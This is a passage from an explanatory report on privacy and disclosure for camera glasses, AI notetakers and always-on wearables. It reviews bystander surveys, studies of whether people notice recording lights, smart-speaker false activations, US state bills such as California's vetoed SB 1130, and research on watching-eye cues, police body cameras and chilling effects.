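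Some new hardware makes disclosure harder. *VueBuds* (Kim, Moudgalya and colleagues, 2026) describes wireless earbuds with small cameras inside. It rates headsets "High", smart glasses "Low-Medium" and its own earbuds "Low" for how clearly they signal their presence to others. It also notes that companies ship over 340 million earbuds a year. People who have learned to check thick spectacle frames for cameras have no reason to check earbuds.

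### What bystanders want and what wearers will give

Whether people adopt any of these designs depends partly on what wearers and bystanders will tolerate. Wang and colleagues surveyed 525 people in China, asking 293 to imagine being near someone wearing camera glasses and 232 to imagine wearing them. The researchers call the first group bystanders, though some scenes made them the wearer's friends or colleagues. The six scenes were a street trip with companions, a shopping mall, a work meeting, a hospital, a private party and a gym.

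On average, the wearers thought recording was reasonable in every scene, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 ranging from 5.92 for the street trip down to 4.17 for the gym, just above the midpoint. Bystanders were more worried than wearers overall (5.07 against 4.59). Depending on the scene, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something about it. Most often they would avoid the camera, and 26% to 51% would ask the wearer to stop. In the professional setting, 35% would accept being recorded, compared with 10% to 15% elsewhere. That may mean people mind less at work, or that they find it harder to object there.

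The researchers also asked about five kinds of information, such as the purpose of a recording and how long the wearer would keep it, and five protections, such as blurring and deletion. Across all the scenes, wearers and bystanders differed significantly on only two of the ten. Bystanders wanted more control over sharing than wearers would give them, and they wanted wearers to ask first. So wearers were fairly willing to explain what they were doing but less willing to let bystanders decide. The gaps were widest in the gym, at 1.04 points for information about sharing and 0.81 for prior consent.

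Most people in both groups considered a recording light inadequate. Adding sounds was popular with both (71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers), but they disagreed about other options. The idea of the wearer telling people appealed to 59.7% of wearers but only 34.5% of bystanders. Bystanders were keener than wearers on automatic phone alerts, perhaps because they didn't want to depend on a stranger to warn them.

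The participants were responding to imaginary scenes, and fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever used such glasses. The researchers recruited bystanders through university mailing lists and wearers through enthusiast groups, so the two groups may have differed in more than the role they were playing. However, only wearers worried less when they were more familiar with the glasses, while bystanders' worries stayed high.

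In a second study, Wang and colleagues paired ten researchers or designers with ten people who used camera glasses. The participants rated 12 technologies from 1 to 7. Four of these signal that the glasses are recording: a ring of lights, a sound, an outward-facing display and a broadcast to nearby phones. Another four let bystanders agree or refuse, through gestures, markers, broadcast preferences or requests on their phones. The rest were face blurring, automatic shut-off in sensitive places, watermarks that identify the device, and a service that tells people when their face appears in uploaded pictures.

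| Technology | What the bystander must do | Researchers' rating for protecting privacy | Users' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of lights around the lens | See it and know what it means | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Permission requests by phone | Have the app and answer each request | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Face blurring | Nothing | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Shut-off in sensitive places | Nothing | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Participants thought permission requests protected privacy well, but the users gave them only 2.6 for convenience. One imagined having to negotiate with 100 people at a tourist site and missing the moment worth filming. Several participants thought gestures and markers put the work on the wrong person, and one said of markers, "It's like victim-blaming." Broadcasts to nearby phones scored 5.05 for protection but only 3.45 for social acceptability.

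The preferred technology depended on the place. For public spaces, 80% of participants chose the ring of lights and no users chose gestures. For places like gyms and changing rooms, 60% to 70% chose automatic shut-off, although satellite positioning can't distinguish a changing room from a café upstairs. Wang and colleagues therefore propose, but haven't built, glasses that adapt to their surroundings, with lights and sometimes blurring in the street, negotiation in meetings and automatic shut-off in changing rooms. Glasses that constantly check where they are would also collect more data about the wearer, and perhaps about everyone nearby.

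Half the participants in the second study were glasses users and half were specialists; none took part simply as a bystander. Their support for lights in public shows what they would find practical, which may not be what a passer-by would choose. One user pointed out a difficulty with every kind of signal: "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?"

### Recording only the wearer

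A wearable that recorded only its wearer would have much less to disclose. The MeMic, a research prototype worn snugly around the neck, keeps its microphone off until the wearer talks. A motion sensor against the skin picks up the vibrations of speech, and the microphone and a light switch on only if a small processor finds that the vibrations pass three thresholds. Both switch off when the vibrations stop. Unlike ordinary voice detection, the MeMic doesn't have to record a little of everyone's speech before it can tell whose it is.

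Its designers tested it on 12 people who read aloud, moved about and listened in silence to a recording. The time it was falsely activated equalled about 7% of their speaking time, and the speech it missed about 2%. Speech is harder to detect in real conversation. Schneegans, Simmon and Beigl, in *Privacy Preserving Continuous Speech Recording using Throat Microphones*, used a throat microphone for a similar purpose and tested it in free discussions. When they set it to make both kinds of mistake equally often, the error rate was between 23% and 30%.

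The MeMic's designers also showed videos of it to 150 people online. About half were told in the video that the pendant recorded only its wearer's speech. The others saw the same video, except that the light was always on and the narrator said the microphone was too. On a six-point scale, people rated the wearer-only version less inappropriate (3.79 against 4.39) and slightly less of a privacy problem (4.76 against 5.08). They were also more willing to wear it around other people.

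These differences are modest, and both versions scored well above the middle of the scale on privacy problems. The light seemed to matter more. The same people rated privacy problems at 3.74 for a pendant with a light and 4.94 for one without. Seeing the two designs one after the other probably exaggerated the contrast. All of these people were also judging a video rather than being recorded themselves.

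The MeMic keeps the wearer's half of a conversation, which can still reveal what the other person said, just as a transcript that leaves out one speaker can. The device would also pick up anyone who talked at the same time as the wearer.

Wareable reported that a similar device, an $89 pendant called the Taya Necklace, was already open for pre-orders. It stays off until the wearer taps it, then uses directional microphones and a model of the wearer's voice to filter out other people. Unlike the MeMic's sensor, this kind of filter has to pick up other people's speech to remove it.

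### The wake word

Smart speakers are meant to follow a sensible rule about listening, but it can fail. Their makers promised that a speaker would send nothing to the company until someone said a wake word such as "Hey Siri" or "OK Google". Until then, it would check a few seconds of sound at a time on the device and discard them. If this worked, guests would need no notice, because a speaker would capture them only when someone in the room deliberately addressed it.

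Smart speakers sometimes activate when nobody has said the wake word. Researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London played 134 hours of television programmes to popular models and found up to 0.95 false activations an hour. Most were brief, but on some devices a tenth of them lasted at least ten seconds.

In 2019 the public learned that people were listening to some of the recordings made by voice assistants. The Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor who reviewed them, and found 153 in which nobody had clearly given the command that activates the assistant. Soon afterwards a contractor told the Guardian that reviewers of Siri recordings regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. Apple apologised and made human review of recordings opt-in.

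Apple and Google were later sued, and both settled while denying wrongdoing. Apple agreed to pay $95 million over Siri in a settlement made public in January 2025, and Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant. The Siri settlement paid up to $20 per device to people who had owned or bought one. A guest whose remark set off the host's speaker was also observed, but could claim nothing without a device of their own.

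In these cases everyone could see the speaker and many people knew the rule, but they had no dependable way to tell when the rule had failed. A light that comes on after a false activation helps only if somebody is looking at it, and by then the speaker may already have sent the remark. The company could also change the rule. Amazon had let owners of some Echo speakers stop their voice recordings from being sent to its servers, but it withdrew the option in March 2025.

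The VueBuds prototype uses a wake word to turn on its cameras, which then send pictures for three seconds. If its detector activated the cameras without the wake word, they would photograph whoever the wearer was facing, and that person would have heard no command and seen no indicator light.

### Who has to ask?

Makers of always-on wearables differ in whom they make responsible for asking permission to record. The simplest approach is to make the wearer responsible in the terms of use, as Plaud does for its wearable recorders. The wearer is there to speak to people directly. But a wearer who meets 30 people in a day would have to interrupt 30 conversations, and the company profits from the recordings whether or not the wearer asks. If the company also uses the data for its own purposes, European regulators' reasoning about smart glasses suggests that it can't rely on the wearer to inform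 people on its behalf.

When Limitless, an American start-up, announced its pendant in 2024, it promised a software "consent mode" that would record a new voice only after that person had agreed aloud. This is closer to what bystanders in the Chinese survey wanted. But the software would have to analyse the voices of people who hadn't agreed, as it would to remove one speaker from a transcript. Meta bought Limitless in December 2025 and stopped selling the pendant.

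Bee, a wristband company that Amazon bought in 2025, has emphasised that it deletes the audio after transcribing it. Deletion makes a leak of someone's voice less likely, but nobody has asked the people whose words are transcribed for their consent.

Devices that stay off until the wearer taps them make disclosure easier, because the moment the wearer decides to record is a natural time to tell people. With an always-on device, the wearer decides once in the morning, before meeting any of the people it will record. Vendors could reasonably make "off" the default and have the device play a sound when recording starts, while wearers ask the people they are talking to for permission. A stranger who sits down nearby on the train after the sound has played would still not be told.

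## Do people notice recording lights, and should the law require them?

Most camera glasses would give the stranger on the train one warning, a small light on the frame that comes on when the wearer records. The light helps only if it is *visible* from the stranger's seat and the stranger *notices* it, *understands* that it means recording, and can *act* on that knowledge. Lawmakers in California and Pennsylvania have tried to require such lights, but the best evidence on whether people notice recording lights comes from laptops.

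### When the light comes on

Meta (2026) says that a white light on its glasses blinks briefly when the wearer takes a photo and keeps blinking throughout a video. The wearer can't switch it off. Meta says it tested the brightness so that people could see the light even in daytime, and its product page calls it "a light you can't miss". The glasses also make a shutter sound, but only the wearer can hear it, because Meta considers a sound audible at a distance impractical.

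France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, is less confident. In *Smart glasses: the CNIL calls for vigilance* (2026), it writes that recording lights appear insufficient because their range is limited, and that some uses give no signal at all. In its explanation of the light, Meta promises that it will come on when the glasses capture something "for your gallery", the wearer's collection of photos and videos, but makes no such promise for a picture the glasses take to answer a question. So the people at the next table in the Antwerp café might have seen no light when the wearer asked about the building, even though the picture went to a company.

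People can also cover or disable the light. Starting with the second generation of its glasses, Meta made the camera switch off when the glasses detect that something is blocking the light. In July 2026 it announced an update that also switches the camera off if someone has damaged the light. Meta also removes advertisements for tampering services and sues the sellers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted that Meta was reportedly testing a prototype that might raise further privacy concerns.

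An unlit recording light is weak evidence that a device isn't recording, because some lights no longer work. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, described a woman who realised during an intimate waxing appointment that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician assured her that the glasses weren't recording, but she had no way to check. *SB 1130* (2026), an analysis of California's bill on wearable recorders by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes this account.

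### Noticing a light on one's own laptop

*Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments at the University of California, Berkeley, on the light beside a laptop's webcam. The researchers told 98 people that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each person spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk on a laptop. At a random moment the webcam recorded for ten seconds, and a blue light came on beside the lens. Everyone then took a short test on paper in front of the same laptop, and the webcam came on for another ten seconds.

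Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything unexpected had happened. Only 27 people said the light or the webcam had come on during the computer task, and nobody said so about the paper test. The researchers then showed participants a list of possible events, such as the screen flickering or a light turning on. With the list, 45% said they had noticed the light during the computer task and 5% during the paper test.

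The webcam's recordings support the higher figures, even though people shown a list may claim to have seen something they missed. Of the 94 people who let the researchers use their recordings, 49% looked at the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper test. In the computer task, everyone who looked did so within four seconds, most of them immediately. This suggests that the light attracted attention mainly when it came on, though ten seconds is too short to be sure.

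In the second experiment, 81 new people watched the talk. For 37 of them, only the ordinary light came on. For the other 44, a translucent red camera symbol also filled the screen, blinked three times, shrank into a corner and kept blinking.

| What people reported | Light only, first experiment | Light only, second experiment | Light and red symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer task: mentioned the signal unprompted | 28% | 16% | 66% |
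| Computer task: chose the signal from the list | 45% | 41% | 93% |
| Computer task: chose "the webcam began recording" | 34% | 38% | 25% |
| Paper test: mentioned the signal unprompted | 0% | 3% | 41% |
| Paper test: chose the signal from the list | 5% | 5% | 59% |
| Paper test: chose "the webcam began recording" | 5% | 5% | 18% |

People were far more likely to notice the symbol than the light alone, especially when they were looking down at a sheet of paper. But the symbol didn't make them more likely to realise that the webcam was recording them. During the computer task, slightly fewer people realised this with the symbol than with the light alone, though that difference could easily be chance. Several people remembered only red arrows or shapes.

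The experiments have some weaknesses. Everyone did the computer task first, so the first recording may have affected how people responded to the second, although Portnoff and colleagues found little sign of this for the ordinary light. The symbol also differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Blinking alone may not be enough. In a pilot test, a light that blinked once every two seconds did not do significantly better than a steady one, though the equipment couldn't make it blink any faster. Meta says it tested how often its light should blink, but it gives no figures for how many bystanders noticed it.

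### From a laptop to a stranger's glasses

The recording light on smart glasses should be harder to notice than the one on a laptop, so the 45% and 5% figures can't be applied directly to glasses. A laptop user sits at arm's length from a light that points straight at them, and knows that the machine has a camera. A customer in a café may be several metres from the glasses, in sunlight, and may take them for ordinary spectacles. When the glasses take a photo, the light lasts only a moment.

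But people look at each other's faces when they talk, and a video can last much longer than ten seconds. Someone chatting with the wearer is therefore a little like a person working at the laptop, while a customer reading a menu at the next table is more like a person taking the paper test. It is plausible, though only a guess, that conversation partners would notice the light fairly often and bystanders would rarely notice it.

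There appears to be no published controlled test of how often bystanders notice the recording light on smart glasses, or how often people in a meeting notice the icon showing that a notetaker is present. The *Compendium of G7 data protection and privacy authorities approaches* (2026), which the CNIL prepared with its counterparts in the other G7 countries, reports that some regulators doubt the lights work because comprehensive field tests are lacking.

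Gao and colleagues describe a related test of how well software detects a light. In a system called BystandARIA, the bystander has a light that flashes a code, and a program looks for the flashes in video from a pair of glasses to decide whether to blur faces. The program detected them with 85% accuracy, though the result depended on lighting, distance and movement. People who don't know to look for a light would presumably do worse.

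For *In Focus, Out of Privacy*, Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues interviewed 15 current and first-time users of camera glasses after they had kept diaries about wearing them. The participants considered the recording signals ineffective, and thought that the glasses' ordinary appearance and discreet controls hid the technology from anyone who didn't know about it. According to Gao and colleagues, the participants blamed the signals' failure on glare, distance, crowds and people's unfamiliarity with the devices. Many of these problems would not have arisen in Berkeley's laboratory.

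The wearers also felt emotionally burdened by having to protect other people's privacy when the glasses did so little to help. There were only 15 wearers, and they couldn't know how many bystanders had seen the light and said nothing. But they had little reason to understate how well the light worked, since an effective signal would spare them awkward conversations.

The Chinese survey by Wang and colleagues found similar doubts on a larger scale. Only 41.3% of respondents imagining themselves as bystanders, and 35.3% of those imagining themselves as wearers, thought a light was sufficient. About two-fifths of each group said that lights were too small and easy to overlook, and over a third said that bright surroundings made them invisible. When asked about additional signals, just 6.1% of bystanders and 18.5% of wearers would accept the light alone. All respondents had seen photographs of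 the lights and read an explanation of what they meant before answering, unlike most strangers on a street.

### Knowing what the light means

People sometimes notice the light without understanding it. Bipat and colleagues' *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019) quotes a wearer of Snapchat's glasses who said that in most clips people were asking, "What's that light?", and that the wearer would tell them these were Snapchat glasses. That answer was probably enough for people who knew the product, but it didn't explicitly tell them they were being filmed. People could also ask only if they were near enough to talk to the wearer.

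In Berkeley's first experiment, 44 people said they had noticed the light during the computer task, but 20 of them did not say that the webcam had been recording. Some may not have realised that they could choose two answers, so that figure probably overstates how many misunderstood the light. Portnoff and colleagues suggest shaping the light like a video camera.

Even a camera-shaped light would show only that someone is recording. The G7 compendium mentions a lawsuit in California alleging that Meta failed to disclose that contractors review videos from its glasses. If wearers didn't know that contractors reviewed their recordings, bystanders could hardly learn it from a light.

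People who understand the signal may still do nothing. Before the experiments, Portnoff and colleagues surveyed 492 webcam owners online, and 19 said the light had once come on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen of them had assumed this was normal or that somebody had made a mistake. The other had a computer infected with malware, and covered the webcam with tape.

Bystanders in the Chinese survey expected to be much more assertive. Depending on the scene, 52% to 80% said they would avoid the camera, and 31% to 39% said they would ask the wearer to delete the recording. No more than 13% said they would complain to anyone in authority. They were predicting their behaviour in imaginary scenes, and it is easier to say in a survey that you would confront a stranger than to do it.

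A rough calculation suggests that few people would notice a recording light, understand it and ask the wearer to stop. In the first Berkeley experiment, 24 of the 98 people both noticed the light during the computer task and said that the webcam was recording. If people in their position objected as often as the Chinese bystanders predicted, 26% to 51% of the time, only about 6% to 12% of everyone recorded would object. In the paper test, three people both noticed and understood the light, which lowers the share to between 1% and 2%. The calculation combines laptop users in California with people in China imagining glasses, so the exact numbers mean little. But even if everyone noticed the light and nothing else changed, the first figure would rise only to between 14% and 28%.

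### California's vetoed bill

In a January 2026 CNIL survey of 2,128 people representing the French adult population, 67% thought smart glasses posed a risk to privacy. They worried about consent, what happens to the data, and misuse such as AI-generated fakes. The CNIL doesn't report whether they wanted a law on recording lights, so the survey is better evidence of a problem than of public support for such a law.

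California came close to adopting one. SB 1130, by State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, passed the Assembly 57 to 14 and received final Senate approval 29 to 10. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026) reproduces the final text, which would have made it a crime to record people with a wearable device without their explicit consent in parts of a shop or office where they reasonably expect privacy. Consumer Reports gave changing rooms and medical examination rooms as examples. An open café table would probably not have qualified. Anyone who broke this rule, or disabled a device's recording signal, could have been fined up to $1,500, jailed for a year, or both.

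From January 2028 the bill would also have prohibited companies from making or selling wearable recorders in California unless the devices had a light, sound or other signal prominent enough that "a reasonable person in the vicinity would be alerted". Companies that knowingly broke this rule would have risked a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Reyes had added a signal requirement at the request of the Assembly privacy committee.

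The wording is stricter than it looks because it concerns whether people would notice the signal. The Berkeley results suggest that a small light could easily fail this requirement. However, the bill specified no distance, lighting conditions or test, so a manufacturer and a prosecutor could have disagreed about how much attention a reasonable person pays to other people's glasses.

The bill's definition of "capture" also excluded temporary processing of data that a device neither stored nor transmitted to another person. Glasses that identified a building without saving or sending the picture would not have needed a signal. If the glasses sent the picture to an AI company, the need for a signal might have depended on whether the company counted as another "person".

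Reyes's bill gave recorded people less protection as it moved through the legislature. According to the privacy committee's July analysis, people recorded in violation of the bill could sue under California's existing privacy law. The final text ruled out private lawsuits over such recordings, so people would have had to rely on prosecutors.

Newsom agreed that reports of invasive recording "demand a legislative response", according to Sataua (2026), in *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*. But he thought the bill could cover certain smartwatches and other everyday devices and cause "significant confusion and unintended consequences". He also said it duplicated laws against recording confidential conversations and recording people where they reasonably expect privacy. When Sataua asked whether he would support a narrower bill, his office referred her back to the veto message.

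His first objection has some merit. The bill covered nearly any wearable device that could record or transmit sound, although it exempted assistive technology, police body cameras and ordinary wireless headphones. A watch that takes voice memos would apparently have needed a signal that people nearby would notice. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the rule to wearable cameras, but that would leave out always-on pendants that record only sound.

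The claim of duplication is less convincing, because the laws Newsom mentioned prohibit certain recordings, whereas SB 1130 would have required devices to reveal that they were recording. Those laws may also have gaps. California's law against filming undressed people in places such as changing rooms applies to a "concealed" camera, and Consumer Reports doubted that it covers glasses worn in plain view.

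### Pennsylvania and Louisiana

Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603 would require a visual signal on every wearable recorder sold in the state and ban devices that block the signal. As introduced by State Representative Joe Ciresi, the bill would also forbid wearers to record anyone without that person's specific permission, with very limited exceptions (Littlechild, 2026, *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light*). Shops would have to give buyers a separate document explaining the rules.

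Unlike SB 1130, this version defines the signal as a light or device that indicates recording. A tiny light would seem to satisfy that definition even if nobody noticed it. A sound alone would probably not, although a blind bystander would need one. The permission rule goes much further than California's and would be almost impossible to obey on a busy street. Sataua reports that in October a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill, apparently an amended HB 2603, that also prohibits devices from using bystanders' biometric data to identify them.

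Louisiana has passed a law on smart glasses that regulates what wearers do but doesn't require a recording light. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 410* (2026) prohibits people from using glasses to film and record, or to transcribe, a face-to-face conversation they are taking part in unless everyone in it has been "specifically notified". It took effect on 1 August as Act 965, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026). As with the state's law on medical scribes, legislators removed a consent requirement before passing the bill, so people need only be notified, according to the Louisiana Legislature's summary of the House amendments.

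A wearer who says "My glasses are recording this" avoids most of the problems with recording lights, because the other person will hear the warning and understand it. A blinking light alone probably wouldn't count as specific notification to someone who didn't know what it was for.

But the law has very broad exceptions. It doesn't apply when wearers record in their own home, vehicle or workplace. It also exempts evidence for legal proceedings, background capture in public places, and conversations the wearer records without taking part. The law therefore gives less protection to someone overheard at the next café table than to the person the wearer is talking to, though Louisiana's separate surveillance law may still protect the person overheard. To claim compensation, people must also show actual damages from intentional recording "and dissemination", so someone recorded secretly may have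 no claim if the recording stays on the wearer's phone.

### Would existing law be enough?

Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, argues that new rules written for smart glasses are premature. She works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. She notes that all 50 states already have laws on recording conversations, many from the 1960s, and that people once raised similar fears about cameras and then camera phones. She also argues that someone who wants to misuse a recording could just as easily livestream from a phone, which has no comparable warning light. Rules for particular places also work for any device. New York's courts, for example, ban smart glasses in courtrooms and forbid visitors to take photos or videos with their phones.

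Ambrose does propose action against accessories that block the light without triggering the glasses' safeguards. Governments already ban jammers that interfere with GPS signals, and many states ban licence-plate covers designed to defeat toll cameras. SB 1130 contained a similar ban, so ITIF and the bill's supporters agree on more than their general positions suggest.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market group, makes a related objection in *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI*. SB 1130 would have prohibited some recordings but not the same recordings made with a phone, so CEI concludes that the bill regulated the technology rather than the harm.

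Smart glasses are comparable to phones for recording sound, because a phone in a pocket can also record a conversation without anyone seeing it. A law against secretly recording speech should probably apply to both. The comparison is much weaker for video. People usually have to hold up a phone and point it to film, which warns everyone in front of it, whereas glasses point wherever the wearer looks. A recording light on the glasses partly replaces that warning.

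Existing laws also protect observed people less than you might expect from the figure of 50 states. Under a one-party consent rule, wearers can record their own conversations without telling anyone. Laws about conversations also do little to protect a person filmed silently from across the street.

A more basic problem is that people can't enforce a right if they don't know that someone has infringed it. The G7 compendium warns that people other than the wearer may not know that glasses have captured their data, and so may never try to see, correct or erase it. In France, recording someone's image in a private place without their consent can bring a year in prison and a €45,000 fine, but someone has to discover the recording first. Jose Saucedo found out about the scribe at his clinic because his medical notes mentioned it, but people filmed by a stranger's glasses have no such notes to read.

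This reply to ITIF is persuasive, but it doesn't by itself justify a law requiring lights. If few bystanders notice a small light, most still won't know they are being recorded after the law requires one. Meta, which sells most of the glasses, already fits a light, so a law that merely required one would change little for the company. Such a law might do harm if it let manufacturers claim that they had told everyone about the recording.

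There are better reasons for a mandate. An official can buy a pair of glasses and test the signal without waiting for a victim to come forward. A law can also require every manufacturer to use the same signal, which people are more likely to learn than a different light for each brand. Rules for manufacturers may also achieve more than rules for wearers. In the Chinese survey, only 42.7% of bystanders and 38.8% of wearers thought legal requirements would motivate people to protect others' privacy, while 76.8% and 61.6% thought moral responsibility would.

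To be worth having, such a law should require manufacturers to show that the signal works. They could test it on people who haven't been told about the glasses, at a set distance, in daylight and in a crowded room, and publish how many noticed it and could say what it meant. This would give SB 1130's "reasonable person" a definite meaning and supply the field tests that regulators say are missing. The signal should also come on whenever the glasses send a picture, even if the wearer has only asked a question.

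Regulators have so far mostly offered advice. The CNIL asks wearers to tell people nearby that they are using smart glasses, turn off functions they no longer need, and switch the glasses off wherever they would have to switch off a phone. It also asks wearers to avoid using the glasses where people wouldn't expect them, and to get consent before using pictures of others. The G7 compendium collects further suggestions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, wants manufacturers to develop new ways of informing bystanders. Canada's privacy commissioner advises buyers to favour devices with a physical mute button or a sliding lens cover. An international working group of regulators, known as the Berlin Group, suggests that very small devices broadcast a signal, because people may not see a light on them. The EDPB's October statement also asked for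 glasses that make recording obvious.

Some places now ban the glasses instead of relying on the light. Ambrose mentions bans in British restaurants, and the compendium lists courts and examination halls. With a ban, customers do not have to watch for a signal, but staff must be able to recognise the glasses. Staff also need to make exceptions, because a blind customer may be using the camera to find a table.

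## Does knowing about a recorder change how people behave?

Suppose the builder sees the notetaker join the call and understands exactly what it does. They might quote their prices more carefully than usual, keep their doubt about the supplier to themselves, or be cautious for ten minutes and then forget about the software. These reactions change a meeting in very different ways, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others, though people often group them together as "the effect of being watched".

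A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid lawful speech or conduct because they think someone is watching. *Habituation* is the weakening of a reaction as people get used to its cause.

| Effect | What the builder might do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Better behaviour | Quote an honest price | Researchers record some people at random, and those people break fewer rules than the rest |
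| Chilling effect | Say nothing about the supplier | People who know about a recorder leave out lawful things that similar people say without one |
| Habituation | Stop thinking about the notetaker | Over weeks or months, the same people go back to talking as they did before |

The chilling effect is the hardest to measure, because researchers have to know what people would otherwise have said. Comparing meetings with and without a recorder is difficult because the obvious way to find out what happened in the unrecorded meetings is to record them. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving one member of each group a fact that counts against the group's plan, switching on a notetaker in half the groups, and checking how often the fact changes the decision. No published experiment appears to have done this with AI notetakers.

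Counting the minutes people speak also doesn't show whether their silence was good or bad. Someone may have held back a cruel joke about a colleague, which is better behaviour, or a warning about the colleague's sums that the meeting needed to hear.

### Eyes above the coffee

The most famous evidence that cues of being watched improve behaviour comes from a coffee room at the University of Newcastle, where 48 members of the psychology division could pay for drinks through an honesty box. For *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) put a banner above the price list that showed a pair of eyes one week and flowers the next. Nobody was likely to see whether a person had paid. Over ten weeks, people paid an average of 2.76 times as much for each litre of milk they used when the eyes were up (42 pence, compared with 15 pence for the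 flowers).

The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.011), but it is based on only ten weekly totals from one room. This appears to be the experiment that Calo cites as a sign that people don't quickly tune out a signal they experience directly. It is poor evidence for that, because each pair of eyes stayed up for only a week before flowers replaced it, and the next pair was a different picture. Nobody had nine weeks to get used to a constant signal.

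Stefanie Northover and three colleagues later combined the results of many experiments in two *meta-analyses* and found that images of eyes, or similar images, made no significant difference to generosity. Northover writes for SPSP, an American society of social psychologists, that one covered how much people gave, in 26 experiments with 2,732 participants, and the other covered whether they gave anything, in 27 experiments with 19,512. Fradera (2016), in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity*, gives the effect sizes as 0.03 and 0.13, where zero means no effect.

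Some researchers had argued that the eyes affect behaviour only in certain conditions, but Northover points out that those conditions vary from study to study. One experiment found an effect only when few people were around, and another only when many were.

Nettle (2022), one of the original experimenters, thinks critics have drawn the wrong conclusion. *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* says the meta-analyses left out the coffee-room study and others like it. The experiments in the meta-analyses had participants who knew they were being studied, and so already felt watched and behaved generously. In the coffee room, people didn't know about the experiment and mostly weren't paying. Nettle knows of no attempt to repeat that study directly, although looser versions elsewhere, including one on charitable donations in a Japanese tavern, have found an effect.

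That defence of the experiment is fair, but the size of the effect is still very uncertain. Images of eyes may also discourage bad behaviour more than they encourage good behaviour. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, a meta-analysis of 15 experiments with 2,035 participants, found that they reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%.

All this research used pictures as observers. Northover distinguishes such images from real observers, citing older studies in which people were more generous or helpful when they knew someone could see them. An AI notetaker is closer to a real observer because the manager can read what it writes, so the weak results for pictures don't show that people ignore real recorders. But they give designers reason to doubt that an eye-shaped icon alone will improve people's behaviour.

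### Cameras on police officers

Police body cameras provide a much larger test, with a real recorder. In 2015 and 2016, the Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, DC randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and left another 1,035 without them. Supporters hoped police and the public would behave better on camera. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock compared the two groups over at least seven months.

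They found no significant effect on anything they measured. Their best estimate was that cameras increased uses of force by 74 per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87. (The standard error indicates how far chance is likely to throw off an estimate.) The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints from the public rose by 57 per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 41, and arrests for disorderly conduct fell by 128, with a standard error of 277.

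The officers did use the equipment. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos each a year, compared with 14 for the others. Yokum and colleagues consider several other explanations for the result:

- People may have been too busy to notice the cameras, or have got used to them.
- Officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together, so the cameras may have influenced both groups.
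- Bystanders' phones and security cameras may already have had whatever effect a camera can have.

They found some evidence against the last two explanations. Neither group's record changed after the cameras arrived, though both should have if the cameras had improved everyone's behaviour. The cameras also made no difference at night, when fewer other people are filming. In earlier trials elsewhere, the use of force rose in some places and fell in others.

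The trial is strong evidence that a recorder doesn't automatically make people behave better, even when it can capture serious misconduct. It provides no evidence about the chilling effect, because the researchers counted incidents in official records and didn't measure what people told the police. A witness could have decided not to name a neighbour on camera without changing any of these figures.

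### Looking up terrorism after June 2013

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed how much internet activity the agency was monitoring. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) used the sudden publicity to look for a chilling effect on Wikipedia use. Wikipedia had already been counting visits to its articles, so the study didn't have to record a group that was supposed to be unrecorded.

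Penney chose 48 articles that matched the terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles had more than 81 million views over 32 months. He estimated how far traffic dropped at the time of the revelations and whether the trend changed afterwards.

| Articles | Immediate change | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
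| All 48 | Fell by over 30% | No significant change |
| The same articles without "Hamas" | Fell by just under 25% | Went from gaining about 41,000 views a month to losing about 26,000 |
| All of English Wikipedia | Fell by about 15% | Kept rising |

The article on Hamas matters because fighting in Gaza drew huge numbers of readers to it in November 2012 and July 2014. Leaving it out is reasonable, but the evidence for a lasting chilling effect depends on doing so. The immediate drop appears with or without the article. Penney argues that even if the general decline on Wikipedia accounts for 15 percentage points of that drop, about ten remain.

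This remainder could still have other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have led unusually many people to read articles about terrorism just before the revelations, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint. If people behave as they predicted, most would keep reading and a minority would stop.

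Other researchers disagree about how long such effects last. Penney describes a study by Marthews and Tucker in which Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by 5% after the revelations. Preibusch, using data from Microsoft's Bing search engine, found that people changed their behaviour but the changes "faded quickly". In an experiment on embarrassing disclosures online, Hermstrüwer and Dickert found little sign of a chilling effect.

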